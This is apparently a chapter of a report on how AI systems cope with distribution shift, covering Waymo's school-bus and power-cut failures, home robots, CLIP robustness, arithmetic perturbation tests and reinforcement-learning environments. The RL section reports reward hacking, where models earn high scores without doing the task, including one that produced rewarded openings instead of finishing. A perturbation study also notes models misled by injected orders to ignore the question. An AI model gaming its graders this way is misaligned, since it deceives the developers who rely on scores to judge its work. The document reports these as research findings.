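By early December 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, and its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that it made the cars better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the violations had happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles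 over school bus safety violations* (2026). But the period after the fix was also much longer, about a year compared with two months, so the rate may still have fallen. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

A remote human assistant's mistake contributed to at least one of the later violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted the assistant, who was in Michigan, to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that six vehicles in all had passed the bus.

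### When every car asks for help at once

Remote assistance failed in another way during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, which affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's software treats an intersection with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm this. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

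A dead traffic light is an ordinary problem for one car, but when a power cut causes thousands of these problems at once, it can overwhelm a support team that is large enough for requests that arrive independently. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Google's eye-screening system in Thailand had a milder version of this trouble when its caution about dark photographs sent more patients to specialists who were already scarce. After the power cut, Waymo updated its cars to cross intersections with dead lights more decisively, Smart Cities Dive reports.

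The freeway incidents also clustered, with seven cars on one day in May and three at one closure in November. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one misreads a scene, such as a confusing set of cones, the next to arrive is likely to misread it too, whereas human drivers differ and only some would make the mistake.

### How dangerous is an average mile?

Waymo's cars still seem to crash less often than human drivers. The company compares its crash rate over miles driven without a human driver with an estimate for human drivers in similar conditions. By November 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, as Potter reports. Waymo produces these figures itself, and they depend on how well its estimate for human drivers matches the streets and times its cars drive. But NPR notes that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding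 AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road.

There is much less evidence on deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect about two deaths if humans had driven the 170 million miles Waymo had reported by May 2026. If Waymo's cars were involved in none, or in four, the difference could easily be chance.

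Crash statistics also reveal little about most of the failures in the table. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed freeway lanes, so neither raised its crash rate. A car that drives past road workers at speed and happens to miss them counts the same as one that took another route. Regulators have to consider what could have happened, so California could call the freeway driving an "imminent hazard" even though Waymo's average record remained good. Average accuracy hid a related problem with the chest X-ray models, where the better models did worse on some groups of patients.

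When a system is redeployed, most of the cost of rare events comes after the launch. Waymo can prepare for a new city with a fixed procedure, but it needs engineers, remote staff and safety committees for as long as the cars are in service. Its fastest remedy for a problem has usually been to stop driving where it occurs, which adds the cost of lost rides.

### Teaching a robot to work in a stranger's kitchen

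Household robots are at an earlier stage than driverless cars. Developers are still trying to make them do ordinary tasks reliably in ordinary homes, so rare events have hardly become a concern yet. Homes also vary more than roads. No law sets the height of a worktop or the shape of a drawer handle, and no company surveys a kitchen before the robot arrives.

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web. People then steer robot arms by remote control through tasks such as folding a shirt, while the system records the images, the instruction and the position of every joint. The network learns to predict the operator's next movements from the camera images. When the robot runs on its own, the network typically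 predicts about a second of movement, the robot carries it out, and the network predicts again from new images.

The web has photographs of almost any kitchen, but hardly any recordings of how a robot's joints should move in one. In *RT-2* (2023), Google DeepMind tested how much pretraining on web images and text helps a robot. The robot succeeded in 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and settings, compared with 32% for an earlier model without such broad pretraining.

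Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, took its robots into homes that had supplied none of their training data. The model in *π0.5* (2025) controls a wheeled robot with two arms. Given an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", it first generates a smaller step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements for that step. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in around 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources, such as different robots, laboratory tasks and the web.

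The researchers varied the number of homes in the training data and measured how much of each task the robot completed in new ones. Performance rose with the number of homes, and with about 100 it roughly matched that of a comparison model that had also trained on data from the test homes. For these tasks, such as putting dishes in a sink or clothes in a basket, training on that many homes removed most of the drop in performance in a new home. Many medical and agricultural studies lack a similar comparison with a model that has also trained on data from the test setting.

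The robot still made many mistakes. It couldn't open drawers with certain handles, its arm could block its view of a spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. More data from the same home would not necessarily solve these problems, since the arm, for example, can block the robot's view in any home.

New tasks need more data than new homes. For *π0* (2024), the predecessor of π0.5, Physical Intelligence used about five hours of recordings to fine-tune the model for the simplest tasks and 100 hours or more for the hardest. Google DeepMind needed much less for short tasks in *Gemini Robotics* (2025). Its model succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of eight tasks with at most 100 demonstrations, which took between 15 minutes and an hour to perform. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because a longer task, such as folding a pile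 of laundry, has many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result.

Changing the robot's body is harder in principle than changing the room. Two robots can receive the same image and instruction but need different joint movements, because their arms have different lengths or bend in different places. This is a concept shift, so training on old recordings can produce the wrong movements for the new body unless the model can identify which body it has. Gemini Robotics succeeded in 63% of trials on average across four tasks after Google DeepMind adapted it to a different pair of arms. Waabi (2026), which makes software for driverless lorries, claims a much better result. It says that software trained on one make of lorry drove another, with different sensors and controls, without new data or fine-tuning, and needed no human intervention from the first mile. Lorries vary less than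 robot arms, since both makes steer, brake and accelerate. Waabi also gives no mileage, so its claim has the same weakness as Wayve's.

A success rate of 63% or 70% would be far too low for a car, which makes thousands of decisions on every trip. A home robot can often try again after dropping a sock, but someone has to step in when it gets stuck, and success rates on separate trials don't measure how often that would happen. Physical Intelligence began to measure this in *π\*0.6* (2025), after letting its robots practise and learn from corrections. One robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. This kind of test is more useful to anyone who wants to leave a robot alone, although this one covered only one chore over a short period.

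## How far has training on very broad data cured the problem?

Physical Intelligence's robots could work in new homes once their training data covered about a hundred others. Developers of language and image models have taken the same approach much further by training on a large part of the public web. Models trained this way lose less performance in a new domain and take less work to adapt to it. It is harder to say how much of the problem remains in the leading models of 2026, because most careful tests used smaller or older models.

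Broad training data helps partly by covering more conditions. A classifier trained on one farm's photographs has no examples of leaves against red soil, but a model trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures probably has thousands. The second farm's photographs then fall inside its training distribution.

Broad data also weakens shortcut features, because few of them hold everywhere. In the earlier example, the background gave the right diagnosis for 95% of the first farm's photographs, and the spots for 85%. Suppose the company adds equally many photographs from each of nine other farms, where workers use their tables in various ways and the background is right only half the time on average. Across all ten farms, the background is right 54.5% of the time and the spots are still right 85% of the time, so a model that has to use one cue everywhere does best with the spots.

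However, a large network can use different cues for different sources. If it can recognise the first farm from the photograph, as one of Zech and colleagues' networks could recognise hospitals from X-rays, it gets the lowest error by using the background there and the spots elsewhere. Pooling data also does not remove a shortcut that works in every source, such as the chest tube in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

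### Adapting a model through its input

Before 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples or more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave three reasons to avoid this. Collecting a large new dataset for every task is often difficult, and a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can easily pick up cues that work only in that dataset. People also don't need such datasets to attempt a new language task, since a short instruction or a few examples is usually enough.

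OpenAI's GPT-3 was the first large demonstration of in-context learning. A language model learns to predict how a text continues. The researchers gave GPT-3 a text that contained worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100 of them, followed by one unfinished example. The most likely continuation of such a text is the answer to the last example, so a model that predicts text well also does the task. The model's weights don't change, so the examples have no effect once the text is gone.

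On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last figure was the highest yet for a system that could not look anything up, including systems fine-tuned for the task. Examples helped large models more than small ones. GPT-3 still did badly on some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. But trying it on a new task required a page of text instead of a new dataset, so redeployment took much less work even where accuracy was lower.

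Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed the second idea. Web documents tend to stick to one subject and format, so a model that predicts them well has to infer what kind of document it is continuing. In simplified form, its prediction is a weighted average over the possible kinds, which they call concepts:

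p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

Each example in the prompt shifts the weight the model puts on each possible concept. Suppose the model starts with equal weight on two concepts, and every example is four times as likely under the first as under the second. After three examples, the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of the first, and the model in effect does only that task.

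On this account, the examples select something the model can already do. Xie and colleagues tested it on a small artificial dataset, where both transformers and an older type of network learned in context and were sensitive to the order of the examples, as large models are. This doesn't show that large models only select existing abilities. GPT-3 could often use an invented word correctly after a single definition. Supporters of the account could reply that GPT-3 had met many definitions in training and recognised the task of applying one. So the disagreement is partly about how general a "concept" can be.

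### How much of the gain is robustness?

Broad training also raises scores on ordinary tests. A better score on shifted data may therefore come from a generally better model, without any special ability to handle the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two. They used the pattern that Miller and colleagues later studied more widely, in which models' accuracy on shifted data follows a line set by their accuracy on the standard test. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

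ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of the model *f* on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted data, and β gives the accuracy on shifted data expected of an ordinary model with the same accuracy on the standard test.

ImageNetV2 is a test set that researchers built by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet. People do about equally well on both, but ordinary models score about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2. Suppose an ordinary model scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2, and a second model scores 75% and 69%. The second model's effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points, its advantage on ImageNetV2 over an ordinary model with the same ImageNet score. A third model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of zero, because the trend line for ordinary models predicts 69% at that ImageNet score.

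Effective robustness can mislead when a method lowers accuracy overall. Networks trained to resist tiny deliberate distortions had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but their accuracy on those frames averaged 8.5 points lower than that of the same type of network with standard training. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a method also raises accuracy on the shifted data.

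In a study of 204 image models, only training on more diverse data gave effective robustness on several natural shifts, which are changes from one collection of unaltered photographs to another. A model has effective robustness if its accuracy after the shift is higher than its accuracy on the original test set would predict. The gains were small, about one to two points for the best models on shifts between datasets. A large training set did not guarantee a gain, and one network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the predicted accuracy.

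CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, did much better. In its announcement, OpenAI described standard vision models as good at one task and hard to adapt to another. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together and dissimilar otherwise. To sort photographs into new classes, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a leaf with early blight", and CLIP picks the caption that best fits each photograph.

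CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of a standard network, the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs in ImageNet's training set. On ImageNetV2 its models lost about 6 points instead of 12, and they also lost less accuracy on sketches, artworks and objects photographed from odd angles.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested the possible causes of its robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one model to match the photographs with their text and another, with the same image network, to predict the usual class labels. The model trained on text was no more robust than the one trained on labels.

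Fang and colleagues also trained a network without a language model, using 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They first trained it on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it on class names that a simple word search had found in the captions. It did about as well as CLIP-style training on the same pictures. They concluded that the diversity of the training pictures explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions helped indirectly, because they made it possible to use a varied collection without paying anyone to label it consistently.

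*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half their accuracy on shifted data. Fine-tuning a broadly trained CLIP model on ImageNet reduced its robustness, though much of it remained. If the crop-disease company fine-tunes a broad model on pictures of one farm's leaves, the model will probably do better on that farm but lose some of its advantage on the next one.

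The advantage also has limits. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard models on the other kinds of shift in its benchmark. One explanation is that the web contains plenty of sketches, paintings and badly framed photographs, so these were never really out-of-distribution for CLIP. The limits are a serious problem only for a company whose new domain is rare on the web.

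### Common things and rare things

If breadth works mainly through coverage, performance should depend on how often something appears in the training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tested this with 34 models, some of the CLIP type and others that generate images from text. They counted how often about 4,000 concepts, such as types of animal or aircraft, appeared in five collections of training data. Zero-shot performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of this count:

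performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

Each tenfold increase in examples yields roughly the same improvement. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a leaf disease adds ten points of accuracy, the next ten points take 9,000 more pictures, and the ten after that take another 90,000. That many pictures of a rare disease may not exist.

Common things may simply be easier to recognise or have clearer captions, which could explain the trend. The researchers answered part of this objection by allowing for training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures, and the trend remained. But the models they studied date from 2023 or earlier and learned from public collections. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the count for the leading models of 2026, because their training data are secret.

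*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in language models. It tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 also did better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with shifts that people rarely use.

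In 2024 the same group repeated some of these tests on o1, a model that OpenAI had also trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. On the cipher, o1 got 92% of the most likely messages right and 47% of the least likely. It improved most on rare variants of common tasks, so the effect of rare tasks had shrunk more than the effect of unlikely answers. By late 2026 o1 is an old model too. Its improvement over GPT-4 suggests that the effect will be smaller in its successors, but doesn't show that it has gone.

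In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained small language models from scratch only on short strings of letters and operations on them, such as moving every letter along the alphabet or rotating the order of the letters. Because the researchers had made all the data, they knew exactly what was out-of-distribution. Accuracy was nearly perfect on familiar combinations of operations and close to zero on some new ones, although the models still wrote fluent-looking steps. The models also struggled with longer strings and unfamiliar formats. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data.

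Critics replied that the models were tiny and had been trained only on these strings. This objection is serious here, because tests of narrowly trained models are weak evidence about what broad training achieves. A language model trained on algebra textbooks and computer programs may have learned to combine operations in general. The experiment does show that writing out steps is not enough without such training. It also shows that a large failure can take little data to repair, since a very small number of examples of a new combination restored most of the lost accuracy.

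### Changing the numbers in a sum

The models tested on school arithmetic are closer to the ones people use. Most of these tests start from GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 word problems. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. If the numbers are changed to 30 and a fifth, the total is 36. A person who can solve the first version can normally solve the second.

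Mirzadeh and colleagues built a test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic, in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions, and the researchers took this as a sign that language models do not really reason.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of these models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions of the problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after the researchers allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. When the models were asked to write a short program instead, larger numbers no longer predicted errors, which suggests that some of the earlier errors came from faulty arithmetic rather than memorised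 answers.

This reply doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because with only 100 original problems, a drop of two or three points could easily go undetected. All 20 models also had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent.

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of large numbers by keeping the new numbers small. Their program works out the formula behind a problem, checks that it gives the known answer, chooses new numbers, calculates the new answer and edits the text. They tested three openly available models and reported that scores fell by 12 to 26 points on 732 changed GSM8K problems, and by less than four points on two collections of simpler problems.

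The larger drops need correcting, however. The researchers changed only problems that GPT-OSS, the strongest of the three models, had originally solved, but they measured every model's drop from 100%, even though the other two had not solved all of those problems. The third column of this table shows the range in which each model's original score on them must lie, calculated from the published totals.

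| Model | All 2,000 original problems | The 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved | The 732 changed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 100% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 81.9–88.0% | 80.6% |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 80.2–86.3% | 74.2% |

If the 732 problems were typical of the 1,885, DeepSeek-R1 lost between 1 and 7 points instead of 19, and Gemma4 lost between 6 and 12 instead of 26. The 732 may not be typical, because the program discarded most of the GSM8K problems it tried to change, probably including many of the longer ones. Some of GPT-OSS's 12-point drop might have occurred even if it had answered the unchanged problems again, since a model's answers can vary from run to run. A few changed problems may also be faulty, because the researchers relied mainly on automatic checks. The effect is probably real for at least some of these models, but it is smaller than the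 headline figures suggest.

Rewording seems to matter less than it used to. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 variants of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Most variants kept the numbers and the answer but changed the wording, added spelling mistakes, altered the layout or inserted irrelevant sentences. The two stronger models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled surface changes such as new wording well. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, had trouble with added text that Gemini ignored.

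All four models did badly when the text contained conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore the question, and when a problem had an impossible premise, such as a shopkeeper handing out minus four apples. They usually calculated an answer to the impossible problems instead of pointing out the mistake, although they were good at noticing when a problem left out a necessary number. McCarthy's complaint about programs that do not recognise their own limits therefore still applies in part.

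None of these three studies tested a leading model of late 2026. Within each kind of test, newer and stronger models have mostly lost less accuracy, and the olympiad results of 2025 show that the best models could already solve hard problems written that year. The leading models therefore probably do not do arithmetic simply by relying on memorised numbers. Tests of school arithmetic cannot show whether they still do worse on unusual material in less familiar subjects.

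### When nobody outside knows the training data

All of these studies depend on knowing, at least roughly, what data the model was trained on. Mohanty and colleagues knew exactly which leaves their network had trained on, so they could test it on others. Outsiders have no such list for most leading models. As *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out, OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training data, so other researchers have to trust the company's own check for test images in that data. Brown and colleagues ran a similar check for GPT-3 and marked or left out results that might have been inflated by overlap between the test and training data.

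The phrase "out-of-distribution" also becomes ambiguous when training has several stages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose a separate definition for each stage. An input *x* is out-of-distribution for stage *k* if its probability under that stage's data is below some threshold:

p_k(x) < τ_k

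An oddly formatted request for a computer program might resemble much of the web text used in pretraining but nothing in the later training on following instructions. The model might then fail to do what the user asked even though it can write the program. More web text would not help much, but training on examples of such requests might. An outsider without access to either dataset would have trouble telling which stage of training caused the failure.

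Wang and colleagues also argue that no amount of training can prepare a model for some inputs, because the answer depends on events after training ended or on private documents, such as the second farm's spraying records. The model has to get this information during use, either from its input or by looking it up. They concede that their formal version of this point is true by definition, but it still limits what broad training data can achieve.

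Even an outsider who has both the training data and text from the new domain can miss a shift. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the text may omit important differences, such as who wrote or labelled it. The usual corrections reweight the old examples to resemble the new ones, so they adjust only for differences that the model can detect. If the second farm's agronomist is more tolerant of mildew, the leaf descriptions may not show it, and the estimated accuracy will then be too high. Lin and colleagues add a worst-case margin that grows with the assumed influence of the missing information. Someone still has to make that assumption, or collect labels from the new domain to check it.

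Researchers have imperfect ways around the secrecy of training data. They can train their own models on known data, as Fang and Zhao did, but these are usually much smaller than commercial ones. They can invent new tasks, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3. Or they can test with material published after training ended, which rules out exact copies but not near copies. For example, a photograph of early blight taken yesterday may look almost the same as thousands the model was trained on.

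The crop-disease company faces this uncertainty with any large model it buys. The model may score highly on public leaf photographs because it recognises the disease in unfamiliar conditions, or because those photographs were in its training data. The company would still need external validation on the second farm to find out which.

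## Does reinforcement learning on some tasks improve others?

The web has plenty of text about accounting but few click-by-click records of people using accounting software. AI companies fill such gaps with reinforcement learning (RL) environments. If practice in one environment also improves a model's work in others, developers will need less new material for each domain. Otherwise, they will have to build environments for each kind of work, as they once collected a dataset for each classifier.

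### How an environment trains a model

The environment determines what the model can see and do, such as opening files and typing into cells in a copy of Excel. A task adds a goal and a grader, usually a program that scores the result, so one environment can host any number of tasks, as *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) points out. If the crop-disease company wants a model to do its office work, one task might be to total last month's fungicide spending by field, with a grader that compares the totals with the known answer.

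The model attempts the same task several times, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. The grader gives each attempt a reward *r*, for example 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. A common method called GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (*r* − average of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

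If the model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, it has a 15% chance of at least one success in eight attempts and a 73% chance in 64. In January 2026 Barber and Denain published a study for the research organisation Epoch AI on the trade in reinforcement learning environments, based on interviews with 18 people from environment companies and AI laboratories. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

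Partial credit can help with harder tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on long office tasks. In a trial, the model fully solved only 16.8% of the tasks within four attempts, so they first trained it on another model's successful attempts, then rewarded it for the share of the grader's criteria it met. They had also tried rewarding intermediate steps, but the model learned to produce openings that earned rewards instead of finishing the task.

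The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the answer in a later version of the code. A loophole in a grader resembles a shortcut feature, and held-out tasks from the same environment usually have the same loophole. Mehta and colleagues therefore treat the held-out score only as a check that training worked, and look for transfer on outside tests.

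### What do 1,000 tasks cost?

Companies build copies of Airbnb, Excel and Bloomberg terminals to train AI models on, as well as code repositories with bugs to fix. The first tasks were in mathematics and coding, but Barber and Denain found growing demand for office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack about $300,000. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that the computation for training on one task costs about $2,400.

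The table adds up the cost of 1,000 tasks, on the assumption that they run in ten software copies.

| | Low prices | High prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks | $0.2 million | $2.0 million |
| Ten software copies | $0.2 million | $3.0 million |
| Training computation | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Total | $2.8 million | $7.4 million |

Without the software copies, the total is $2.6 million to $4.4 million. When tasks are cheap, most of the money goes on computation, so choosing cheaper tasks may not save money overall. If a fifth of the $200 tasks had faulty graders, the company would waste $480,000 of computation on them, more than twice what it paid for all 1,000 tasks. Training on them might also teach the model to cheat. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence.

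The quality of environments is hard to maintain as production grows. Environment companies told Barber and Denain that they can find experts to write tasks but struggle to manage them and check their work. One researcher complained that many website copies are hastily generated with AI and too buggy to use. Prices could fall a lot if AI systems learned to build reliable environments.

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computation for research and development in 2026. These figures date from January 2026 or earlier, and Barber and Denain expected the trade in environments to look quite different within a year.

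Some interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. One founder said these tasks are easy to make, but training on them transfers less well to other abilities. Experiments on transfer only partly support this, because the result also depends on how the model is trained.

### Changing the rules of a game

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, whereas RL rewards answers that the model finds itself. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on an 11-billion-parameter model. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It was trained to answer with compass directions such as "north", then tested on using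 "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rules.

Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules, measured per game for the card task and per step for the navigation task.

| Task under new rules | Before | After supervised training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, in words | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
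| Cards, in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, in words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Supervised training left the model almost unable to navigate under the new rules, probably because the model kept giving the kind of answer it had practised. RL improved every score, although the model still failed about 85% of the card games. RL's gains were larger when only the scenery changed. After RL on routes in New York, the success rate in cities around the world rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, while supervised training lowered it to 11.1%.

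The paper's title overstates the contrast between the methods. RL without supervised training failed in every run, because the original model rambled and the grader could not find an answer to reward. RL also failed to rescue a model that had already received too much supervised training. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the supervised examples. It also cites work in which small models trained on a stronger model's answers reasoned better than models trained by RL.

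Both of Chu and colleagues' tests changed a task the model had already trained on, so they measure how much of a skill the model keeps under new conditions. They don't show whether learning the card game would improve performance on other tasks.

### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other subjects, and the training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or family. To check this, the researchers trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy to reproduce a stronger model's worked solutions and another using only a reward for correct answers.

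| Test | Original model | Supervised | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

RL on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points and left instruction-following intact, while supervised training made both worse. But some gains may have little to do with mathematics. The original model had not been trained to answer questions in a set format, which may be why it scored only 10.7 on planning. Both kinds of training raised that score above 65, perhaps mainly by teaching the model to format its answers correctly.

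Huan and colleagues suggest that RL does less damage than supervised training because it changes the model less. In RL, the model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly strengthens things it could already do, whereas supervised training pulls it towards another model's way of writing. Their measurements of the model's word choice support this explanation, but a measure of its internal representations fits less well. On mathematics, the representations shifted by 8.5 after RL and 19.2 after supervised training, but on tests that need little reasoning they shifted by 36.9 and 38.2. The second difference is too small to explain why the supervised copy collapsed on those tests and the RL copy improved.

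The subject also matters. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a collection of 92,000 graded problems from six domains. They started with 685,000 problems and removed duplicates, unreliable items, and problems that a weak model nearly always solved or a strong model never did. They then trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, either on 3,000 problems from one domain or on all six sets together, and tested each model on every domain.

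Performance on mathematics, coding and science improved after training in other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means predicting a program's output without running it, improved substantially only after training on problems of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues point out that mathematics, coding and science are common in pretraining data and the other three are rarer. They argue that RL on almost anything can bring out a skill the model already learned in pretraining, but that a less familiar skill has to be learned from its own examples. This resembles the earlier finding that models do better on things that appear often in their training data. Their explanation remains an interpretation, because the experiment did not vary the pretraining data.

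*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) further supports this account. Training small models on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved their mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics helped less with chat. The models improved on open-ended requests only when another model scored their answers, and they improved more when the training requests were more open-ended. A company that wants its model to write better reports therefore can't rely on training it on mathematics tasks, even though those are the easiest to grade.

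Selecting harder problems can also reduce transfer. Cheng and colleagues found that filtering by difficulty improved results within a domain but worsened them in others. When a model trains on several domains together, a change that helps one may hurt another. *CARE-RL* (2026) lists remedies such as rebalancing the tasks, training on the domains one after another, and adjusting conflicting updates.

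### When the tools change

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Office software changes while people are using it, so an agent has to cope with new names, error messages and procedures. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem under the name OpenAgent. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 12 tools for looking up information about places, such as finding a name from a telephone number or a ticket price from a name. They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning and one by RL on 6,050 examples, then changed one thing at a time in the test.

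| Change in the test | Supervised agent | RL agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| A label in the tool format renamed | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| Medical registration instead of places | 59.2% | 87.8% |
| Irrelevant text around the request | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Order of the tools reversed | 39.7% | 43.6% |

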